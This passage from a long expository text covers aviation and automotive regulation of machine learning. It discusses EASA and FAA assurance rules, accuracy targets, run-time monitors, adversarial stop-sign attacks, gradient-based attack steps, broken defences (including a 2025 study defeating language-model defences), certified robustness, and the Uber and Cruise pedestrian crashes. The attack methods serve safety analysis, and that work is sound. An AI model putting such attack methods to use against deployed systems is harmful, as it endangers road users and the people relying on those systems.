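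Next, the developer has to show generalisation, which means good performance on inputs outside the training data. EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the model could do on those inputs than on its training data. An FAA research project with Daedalean tried the W-shaped process on a network that guides light aircraft to a runway. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the network found runways it hadn't trained on as well as those it had. This demonstration is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a bound, which has to hold for all the runways in the operating domain.

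The developer must also show that the model is robust, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise don't change its output much and that it behaves acceptably in unusual conditions. EASA is considering mathematical proof as evidence of robustness, but for a neural network that processes camera images, a proof could cover only slight changes to individual images, not dirt on the lens or low sun.

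The second V covers moving the model to the aircraft's hardware. Developers train networks on powerful computers with software that isn't suitable for avionics. To fit the model onto an aircraft processor, they may rewrite it in another language and store its weights with fewer digits. They must then show that the model still performs as before. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can't check this on the hardware and software separately, so they have to test the model after integrating it. If the processor or the software around the model changes later, the company must work out which evidence it needs to produce again.

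EASA also wants the system to record data in service and to give users explanations suited to their work. A pilot with seconds to react needs the other aircraft's position and the system's confidence level, while an accident investigator needs the images and the network's outputs. The MLEAP research project, which EASA reported on in 2024, turned the W-shaped process into a practical development pipeline, but companies still have to decide how good their model must be.

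### From a safety target to a model's accuracy

By design, DO-178C does not use failure rates for software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require failure rates for learned components, and gives a method for working out how well the model must perform.

Pai's example is a system that watches for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the pilots if they are approaching a closed area. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out. The pilots should see the signs anyway, so a failed alert counts as minor, and the target is at most one failure per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, which divides a target among the parts that could cause the failure, limits the network to 4 failures in 10,000 flights. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000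 for each taxi operation.

The network gets several chances to detect each sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 15 metres a second, and the system has to detect signs from 85 metres away. The pilots take three seconds to react, which uses up 46 metres, and hard braking uses another 20. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at ten a second.

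An ordinary program then counts the detections and confirms a sign if there are at least 6 in the 12 images. The alert fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly i misses is

C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. Adding this up for every i from 7 to 12 gives the chance that the alert fails.

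| Chance of missing the sign in one image | Chance that the alert fails |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 2 million |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 (the target) |
| 20% | 1 in 260 |

Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which leaves a margin below the limit of 12.4%. But developers can measure the miss rate only on a sample of images, and the true rate may be higher. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured and true rates differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of independent samples.

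Pai takes ε as 0.012, half the margin between 10% and 12.4%, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger difference. The developers then need at least ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) images, which comes to 26,393. Halving ε would quadruple the number of images needed. The figure is cautious because the inequality holds for any distribution of the data, and Pai notes that other methods could justify a smaller sample.

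The network misses one image in ten, and the figure of one failed alert in 20,000 is correct only if those misses are independent. They aren't, because the 12 images show the same sign within about a second, and whatever hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.

Suppose 1 sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images. This would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the miss rate per image, and the network could still meet its 10% requirement. But the faded signs alone would cause five times as many failed alerts as the target allows.

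Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to derive the requirements, and that developers must verify these, including the target for the complete alert, on realistic sequences of images. This is sound advice, but it makes the 10% figure a design goal, and the real evidence has to come from testing complete alerts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2 in 10,000 alerts fail, testers would need about 15,000 separate approaches to signs without one failed alert.

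The gap between the two kinds of evidence grows as targets get stricter. If the target were a hundred times lower, a network that misses 6% of images would still satisfy the formula, but the number of faultless approaches needed would rise to 1.5 million.

Pai's example also leaves out false alarms and assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign. Pai says the requirements are too optimistic until the method covers these cases. Stopping an aircraft for a sign that isn't there would be the same kind of failure as SMIRK's ghost braking.

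### General rules in Europe, single cases in America

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which adapt the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply these general rules to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

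The proposal sorts systems by how much authority the AI has, separately from the software levels A to E. At AI level 1, the AI assists a person, and at AI level 2, it works with a person and may act under supervision. AI level 3 is advanced automation, in which a person may be far away or absent. NPA 2025-07 covers the first two levels. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also covers AI level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The comment period closed in August.

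EASA has published guidance for kinds of AI that it doesn't expect to approve for years. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at AI level 2 before 2035, and none before 2050 for AI whose decisions a person can't override. In the meantime, companies with a product can apply for approval under special conditions based on the draft guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first such approvals by the end of 2025.

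The FAA began a few years later and works from individual applications like the one from Collins. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency favours existing rules wherever they are adequate and recommends starting with minor functions. It plans to write more general standards as it gains experience. An applicant can therefore get an answer sooner, but that answer applies to one case, so the next company may not be able to predict what the FAA will require.

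The two authorities also differ on what counts as good evidence. EASA's learning assurance is mainly a disciplined process, much like DO-178C. The FAA worries that such a process provides too little evidence about the model installed on the aircraft. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that model and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, how much a small change in the input alters the output, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs. The FAA also wants to know how the model handles inputs outside its operating domain.

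The FAA has good reason to ask for this. Littlewood and Strigini objected to DO-178C on the grounds that good practice doesn't imply any particular failure rate. The objection applies even more to machine learning, where a careful team can follow every step and still get a poor model. But testing can't show that a system meets the target for catastrophic failures, so neither authority can rely on measurement alone at level A.

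NASA and the FAA have also worked on the Overarching Properties, a more general alternative to DO-178C. An applicant argues that the specified behaviour is the right one, that the product behaves that way in all foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in the product is harmless. The third claim is very hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can list everything the network does beyond its specification.

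Pilots and manufacturers disagree about how strict the rules should be. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. AIA, the American aerospace manufacturers' association, argues that AI should not have to meet higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. The manufacturers are right that the acceptable risk should be the same, but the same evidence may not be enough, because a developer of ordinary software can read the code and trace it to the requirements. The pilots' position, taken literally, would rule out PilotEye even if it detected gliders far better than pilots do.

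### A standard that stops at level C

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C because an international committee wrote it with their participation. A similar committee is writing a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The new standard follows the W-shaped process and leaves DO-178C in place for the program that runs the model. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the committee had scheduled the first release for mid-2026.

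That release covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA has set the same limit for early applications. A company can't avoid the limit by calling the network a small part of a larger system, because the network must meet the full requirements of whatever level the safety assessment gives it. For now, a neural network can therefore perform only functions whose failure would, at worst, greatly increase the crew's workload or cause some injuries, which rules out flight controls.

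Both authorities had reservations about the draft. EASA wanted it in time to support its own rules, and wanted it to cover air traffic control as well as aircraft. The FAA objected to its emphasis on process. If the two accept different evidence, a company that sells in both Europe and the United States will have to do much of the work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins, warn that the cost could keep the technology off aircraft altogether. They want the authorities to recognise each other's findings and run some early projects jointly, which is close to what is happening with PilotEye.

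The authorities agree that models must not learn in service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will initially consider only learned AI. PilotEye complies because its network stays the same in flight and mechanics install tested updates on the ground.

This rule ensures that the version in flight is the one that was tested, but it slows improvement. If pilots discover that PilotEye misses a new type of drone, Daedalean can collect images and retrain the network within weeks. But the retrained network may be worse at finding gliders, so the safe approach is to repeat most of the tests.

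### Monitors as a route to more critical uses

If nobody can show that a network is good enough for level A or B, engineers can try to keep the aircraft safe when the network is wrong by adding a run-time monitor that can hand control to a simpler backup. They can develop the monitor, the switch and the backup as ordinary software under DO-178C, to the level the whole function requires. EASA is studying monitors as a possible way to meet its requirements.

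The US Air Force has used the same idea to guard against errors by human pilots. Since 2014, its F-16 fighters have carried a system that constantly calculates whether a standard recovery, rolling upright and pulling up hard, would still clear the ground. When the recovery is about to become impossible, the system flies it automatically. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The system can detect the danger from a terrain map and the aircraft's position, without any information about what the pilot is trying to do.

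In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated a safety system for machine learning in which several different monitors checked a neural network as it steered a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft stayed safe even when the network was defective.

A monitor must detect an error while there is still time to act. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 30 knots, as in Pai's example, with 5 metres between its wheels and the edge of the pavement. If the network mistakenly steers 3 degrees off course, the aircraft drifts sideways at 0.8 metres a second. Automatic braking would stop it after another metre of drift, so the monitor can wait until the aircraft is 4 metres off its line. If the monitor only alerts the pilots, they need three seconds to react, so it must alert them when the aircraft is 1.5 metres off.

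At 10 degrees off course, the aircraft drifts sideways at 2.7 metres a second. Automatic braking then needs 3.4 metres of the available 5, so the monitor must act within the first metre and a half. Even an immediate alert to the pilots would come too late, because the aircraft would leave the pavement in under two seconds. But a very tight limit would trip the monitor during normal steering, and crews might start to ignore it or switch it off.

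If a network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the target is one catastrophe in a billion hours, the monitor and backup together can miss at most one in a million of those failures. That is as hard to demonstrate as any other very low failure rate. It also requires the monitor to fail independently of the network, which it won't if both depend on the same camera.

Steering errors show up in the aircraft's position, which other instruments can measure, but when PilotEye misses a glider, its output looks the same as it would in an empty sky. A monitor could compare the camera's results with ADS-B, but that would catch only missed aircraft that broadcast their position, and PilotEye's main purpose is to find the ones that don't. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a joint study with Daedalean, examined detectors of unfamiliar inputs for this task. Such a detector can warn of thick haze, for example,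 but if the network misses a glider in an image the detector doesn't flag, there is no warning. Catching that error would require a second kind of sensor, such as radar, and the safety argument would then depend on how often both sensors miss the same aircraft.

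## Altered stop signs and the limits of adversarial testing

The stress tests of ACAS X looked for failures that were likely to happen, but an attacker can use any failure they can cause, even an unlikely one. An attacker's main tool against a machine learning model is the adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The best-known one is a stop sign with a few stickers on it.

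### The sticker experiment

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tried to make two image classifiers for road signs classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They had built both classifiers themselves, training one on photographs of American signs and the other mainly on German ones. On ordinary test images, the classifiers were right 91% and 95.7% of the time, respectively.

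The team used a computer to design the changes, then printed them and fixed them to signs. They photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also drove towards some of the signs at up to 20 miles an hour, filmed them with a smartphone and classified every tenth frame.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success in still photographs | Success in drive-by frames |
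|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that resemble graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates are high, but the setup favoured the attackers. They knew every weight in both networks, and they cropped each picture by hand so the sign always filled it the same way. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly, the classifiers gave the wrong answer the attackers had chosen only 70% and 60% of the time, although 90% and 100% of the answers were still wrong.

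A car also has to find the sign in the whole scene, which requires a detector rather than a classifier. A reply from October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues then improved their method until it worked on a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs had consistently fooled the system in one commercial car.

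### The retest on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large test on commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands and recreated three published attacks, including Eykholt's, in versions meant to hide a sign from the car. Carmakers keep their networks secret, so the team designed the stickers against two publicly available detectors and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

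Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs (one does both), which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The team drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park. Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks moved from one model to another. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, and they worked every time.

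One likely reason for the difference is that stickers tuned to one network exploit that network's weights, and the carmakers' networks have different weights. Wang and colleagues found another possible reason, which is that cars can keep a sign in memory after it is out of view. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory.

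This makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there were ten such moments and the outcome at each were independent, stickers that work 90% of the time would hide the sign at all ten on only 35% of approaches. Stickers that work half the time would do so on about one approach in 1,000. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of some attacks that had scored roughly 50% to 90% by the usual measure. With memory included, those attacks succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the whole network.

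The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection is enough.

Memory can't explain most of the failed attacks in the test, though. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the car fooled by two attacks had it. Differences between the networks are a more likely explanation, but outsiders can't check this.

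The retest is good evidence that stickers from a research paper won't fool most cars. It is much weaker evidence that a car would withstand a determined attacker, who could buy one, see which stickers fail and adjust them.

### How an attack finds its changes

Attackers treat the task as an optimisation problem. Let x be the list of pixel values in an image and y the correct answer. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is. The attacker looks for a list of changes δ that solves

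maximise ℓ(x + δ, y), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the image looking the same to people. Researchers often set it at 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

During training, a computer calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The same calculation works for each pixel value, and the resulting list of responses is called the gradient. The standard attack uses it as follows:

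1. Calculate the gradient for the current image.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε from the original.
4. Repeat until the model gives a wrong answer or the attacker gives up.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, repeated these steps between 100 and 10,000 times per image.

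A simple model shows why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. Suppose the model takes the 3,072 values of a small colour image, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each by either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "stop sign", and one image scores 0.5. An attacker who changes every value by 0.03, in whichever direction lowers the total, reduces it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. The total is then about −0.42, so the model no longer classifies the image as a stop sign.

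If the changes are the same size but go up or down at random, they mostly cancel. The total then typically moves by about 0.017, a thirtieth of the change needed to flip the answer. Random testing would almost never find the error that the attacker finds every time.

A physical attack has to work from different distances and angles, so Eykholt and colleagues optimised one set of changes over many photographs of the sign. They confined the changes to sticker-shaped areas and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce accurately.

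### Adversarial training

The defence that matches this attack is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images. They look for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. At each step, the developers attack the current version of the model, then adjust its weights so that it classifies the altered images correctly. They have to generate new attacks each time because the old ones lose their effect when the weights change. If each attack takes ten rounds, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

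Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change the developers trained on. Athalye and colleagues note that a model trained on small changes to every pixel gains only limited protection when the attacker measures the size of a change differently, for example by allowing large changes to a few pixels. A sticker on a stop sign makes large changes to a small part of the image.

### Defences that passed their own tests

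Researchers have proposed many other defences, but most seemed effective only until someone attacked them properly. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to attackers, sometimes unintentionally. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

Some defences clean the image before passing it to the network, for instance by removing noise. If the cleaning step is not a smooth function, there is no gradient through it, so the standard attack fails. But because the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, an attacker can run the cleaning step normally and ignore it when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong each time but good enough for the attack to work over many iterations.

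Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is only blocking the attack used to test it. One is that an attack fails even when it may change the image without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, since it could replace the image with a different one, so a failure means that the attack is bad and is not evidence of how robust the model is. Another sign is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

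After this, researchers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, but these tests still missed weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated 13 more published defences, even though their designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy worked on all 13, and the paper concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) got past 12 recent defences for language models, with success rates above 90% against most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero.

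Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one method that breaks a defence, while a defender has to show that no method does.

The arithmetic of failure-free testing doesn't help the defender either, because it covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried. The next attacker can choose another kind, perhaps after reading the test report. So the second condition for checking first, that tests are good evidence about later use, isn't met, and a larger test can't fix that.

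### How robust the best models are

With more than 3,000 papers on the subject, it was hard to tell which defences worked. RobustBench is a public ranking of models, all tested with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks. Its main list uses small images of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, with ε set at 8 out of 255.

| Model on the main list, April 2026 | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
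|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Current leader, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Models have improved, but the best one still gets a quarter of the images wrong under attack. On the harder version with 100 kinds of object, the best RobustBench score is 42.66%. Even these figures may be too high, because a better attack can only lower them. The second-ranked model on the main list scored 75.28% under the standard attacks, enough to lead the ranking, but an attack adapted to it lowered its score to 73.10%.

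The leading model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which found that more computing power and better synthetic training images would help only up to a point. The researchers also showed people the attacked images that their model got wrong, and people got many of them wrong too. Some of the "small" changes had evidently altered what the image showed. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible target, and the model is closer to human performance than its score of 73.71% suggests.

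Robust models also tend to do worse on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with normally trained models of the same or similar network design. The 30 robust models for ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, classified 73.1% of ordinary images correctly on average, 8.5 percentage points less than their normally trained counterparts. They got 46.7% right under attack.

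Suppose a normal model gets every attacked image wrong, as the undefended one on RobustBench does. With Bunzel's averages, the robust model then makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images it receives. An attacker will pick the most harmful errors, so the threshold for reducing harm may be much lower. But cars hardly ever encounter altered signs. A carmaker that adopted the robust model to defend against stickers could easily cause more accidents than it prevented.

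### What a certified radius guarantees

A mathematical guarantee would end the contest between attackers and defenders, at least for the changes it covers. Exact proofs work only on fairly small networks, such as those for ACAS Xu. Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave it a firm mathematical basis.

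The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. The most common answer becomes the answer of the whole system. If the network gives that answer with probability p, which must be above one half, no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the system's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a normal distribution below it. For p = 0.99 this is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

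The formula comes from the worst network that would still give the answer 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues showed that this network divides all possible images with a flat boundary. The boundary must lie 1.16 from the original image for 1% of the noisy copies to land beyond it. If an attacker moves the image 1.0 straight towards the boundary, it is still 0.16 short. About 63% of the noisy copies are then on the original side, so the answer stays the same. The answer changes only when the image reaches the boundary, where half of the copies fall on each side.

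Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the developers estimate it from the noisy copies. As in failure-free testing, they need about 300 copies that all get the same answer to be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99. For a camera that supplies ten images a second, like SMIRK's, the network would have to run 3,000 times a second. Even 100,000 copies per image would increase the radius only to about 2.0.

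The noise also makes images harder to classify. In the 2019 tests on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers at a radius of 1.0 for 37% of the images, and the system's ordinary accuracy was 57%.

The radius measures the total change to an image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values (on a scale from 0 to 1). Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one value by the full scale, or 1,000 values by about 3% of the scale each. Stickers change an image far more than this. If they cover 1,000 pixels, with three colour values each, and change every value by half the scale, the total change is 0.5 × √3,000, or about 27.

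Fog produces an even larger distance. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and brightening each by a tenth of the scale gives a distance of 39. The picture may look only a little paler to a driver, but the distance is very large because the formula adds up the changes in all the pixels without regard to what they show.

Smoothing can also certify a wrong answer when a network sees an unfamiliar object, because it guarantees only that the answer stays the same near a given image. If the network mistakes an overturned lorry for open sky on 99% of the noisy copies, smoothing will certify "open sky" with a radius of 1.16.

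Adversarial training scales poorly to large models and protects only against particular kinds of attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### Estimating failures under random changes

Levy and Perl proposed in April 2026 that regulators instead ask how often a model fails when its inputs change at random. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of changes the model must tolerate. The developer then tests the model on random changes within that range, and the model passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the limit.

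Separating the stages is a good idea because it forces someone accountable to state how much risk is acceptable. The tests also don't require access to the model's weights, so an independent laboratory could run them and repeat them after every update.

Levy and Perl suggest dividing an automatic brake's permitted risk among causes such as glare, lens scratches and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. If glare affects 2% of driving and the model fails in 1 in 1,000 of those cases, glare adds a failure rate of 1 in 50,000. This example is only a proof of concept, and they give no results for a real brake.

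The method extrapolates from the samples. For each altered image, the tester records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these figures follow a normal distribution, or do so after a standard transformation, the tester can calculate how often one would be high enough to cause an error, even if no error occurred in the test. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the figures sometimes don't fit this pattern, and that sampling can miss a small region of inputs where the model fails badly. On the ACAS Xu networks, the estimates were within 1% of exact counts. That may be accurate enough to tell a 5% failure rate from a 10% one, but it doesn't show that the method can detect a rate of one in a billion.

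Their example nevertheless sets a target of one in a billion. They would use Hoeffding's inequality, as Pai did for airport signs, to calculate how many samples the developer needs. A margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 quintillion samples, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million samples a second. Failure-free testing would need only 4.6 billion samples, or about 77 minutes at the same speed, if the model never failed. They also state the target per hour of driving but compare it with a failure rate per image, and a camera like SMIRK's takes 36,000 images an hour.

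For random changes to images, showing that the simulated glare resembles real glare and that the list of causes is complete can be harder than finding enough computing power. The National Academies show photographs of stop signs in harsh conditions that a model trained on clear images would have difficulty recognising. If the authority's range of changes left out such conditions, the model could pass the test and still fail in bad winter weather.

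Levy and Perl are right to explicitly exclude attackers, because an average over random changes can't represent them. The simple model above would easily pass their test but fail against every competent attack.

### When to assume an attacker

For most safety-critical systems, a regulator mainly needs to know how often the system will cause serious harm in its operating domain. Neither a RobustBench score nor a certified radius measures this rate. Estimating it requires tests under realistic conditions, including enough of the rare and dangerous ones. Searching for the worst case is still useful for finding faults, as it was for ACAS X.

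A regulator should assume that someone will try to attack a system if outsiders can influence its inputs, have a reason to do so, and could cause more harm through the model than by simpler means. Collins's altitude adviser gets most of its inputs from the aircraft's own systems, so outsiders can hardly influence them. Chat models are at the other extreme, since anyone can type anything into them.

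Road signs are an intermediate case. A vandal who wants to cause a crash can already steal a stop sign, which endangers human drivers too. But an attack on a machine learning model can be repeated on a larger scale, because someone could buy one car, experiment in private and publish a design that works on every car with the same software. Wang and colleagues found two designs that fooled one car every time, and its manufacturer has presumably sold many with the same weakness.

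When an attack is plausible, no single failure rate describes the risk, because the risk depends on who attacks and how hard they try. The regulator can still ask how much damage a successful attack could do and whether a second source of information would limit that damage. A map of known stop signs would be one such source, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any brand they tested used anything except the camera.

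The regulator can also ask how quickly the manufacturer could repair a weakness. Wang and colleagues reported the two successful attacks to the affected carmaker. If the carmaker retrains the network to resist them, attackers can look for weaknesses in the new version.

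## Driverless cars: two crashes and the 2026 UN regulation

The two crashes that did most to shape the regulation of driverless cars in the United States happened without an attacker. In each, a car encountered a pedestrian in an easily imagined situation that its designers had not properly planned for.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber system was driving a Volvo SUV at about 45 miles an hour along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

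The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software took her for at each moment:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
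| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors worked, and the system tracked her until the crash. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A person walking at a normal pace covers more than five metres in four seconds, so a simple plot of her positions would have shown her heading into the car's lane.

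The software also did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. It predicted movement partly from an object's assumed goal, such as following a lane, but it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing in the middle of a block.

When the software finally detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in any emergency that called for hard braking, so that it could check for a false alarm or the human operator could take over. The operator got no warning when this second began. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after the wait, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

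Uber was trying to avoid what SMIRK's developers called ghost braking, which is a real hazard. But if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 23 miles an hour instead of 39. This estimate assumes the system's existing limit on braking force and the faster build-up of force that Uber allowed after the crash.

The design relied on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's.

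Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

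A basic hazard analysis should have revealed that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew about this hazard, since it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for such pedestrians. It could have tested the software with the same dummies. It could also have checked whether operators were a dependable backup by reviewing a sample of the cabin recordings. But Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

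Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Repetition did not correct a wrong assumption in the design.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after a human driver had hit her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

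The pedestrian entered a crosswalk against the signal and crossed in front of the Cruise car, which accelerated towards her because it predicted she would be out of its way in time. She then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her path. The software's predictions for her and for a Nissan in that lane were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not check for collisions between other road users.

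The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car kept its speed and soon lost track of her. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the engineering firm Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have prevented the collision. The car sent its braking command half a second later and struck her at 18.6 miles an hour. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

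The car then made her injury worse by dragging her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It had misclassified the crash as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over to the kerb, and it moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It stopped again because it detected a wheel slipping, not because it detected a person, although her lower legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout. If it hadn't detected the wheel slip, it might have gone on for 100 feet.

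She survived with severe injuries. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so this crash resembles the MCAS accidents. The car carried out a manoeuvre that its designers considered safe when it was dangerous to do so. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape on a busy street, but a hazard analysis of the manoeuvre itself should have covered the case of someone under the car. A track test with a dummy could have shown whether the sensors would detect a person there.

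Koopman argues that after such an impact, the car should not have moved without approval from Cruise's remote staff. They connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman's second paper on the crash, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), says that keeping a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging. That is plausible, but the Tempe crash showed that a safety driver helps only while paying attention.

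### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged her. The law firm Quinn Emanuel established this in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. That day, Cruise's staff briefed the San Francisco mayor's office, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and the federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They did not mention the dragging in any of these meetings.

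Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of its car dragging the pedestrian and wait for questions, but internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after the impact.

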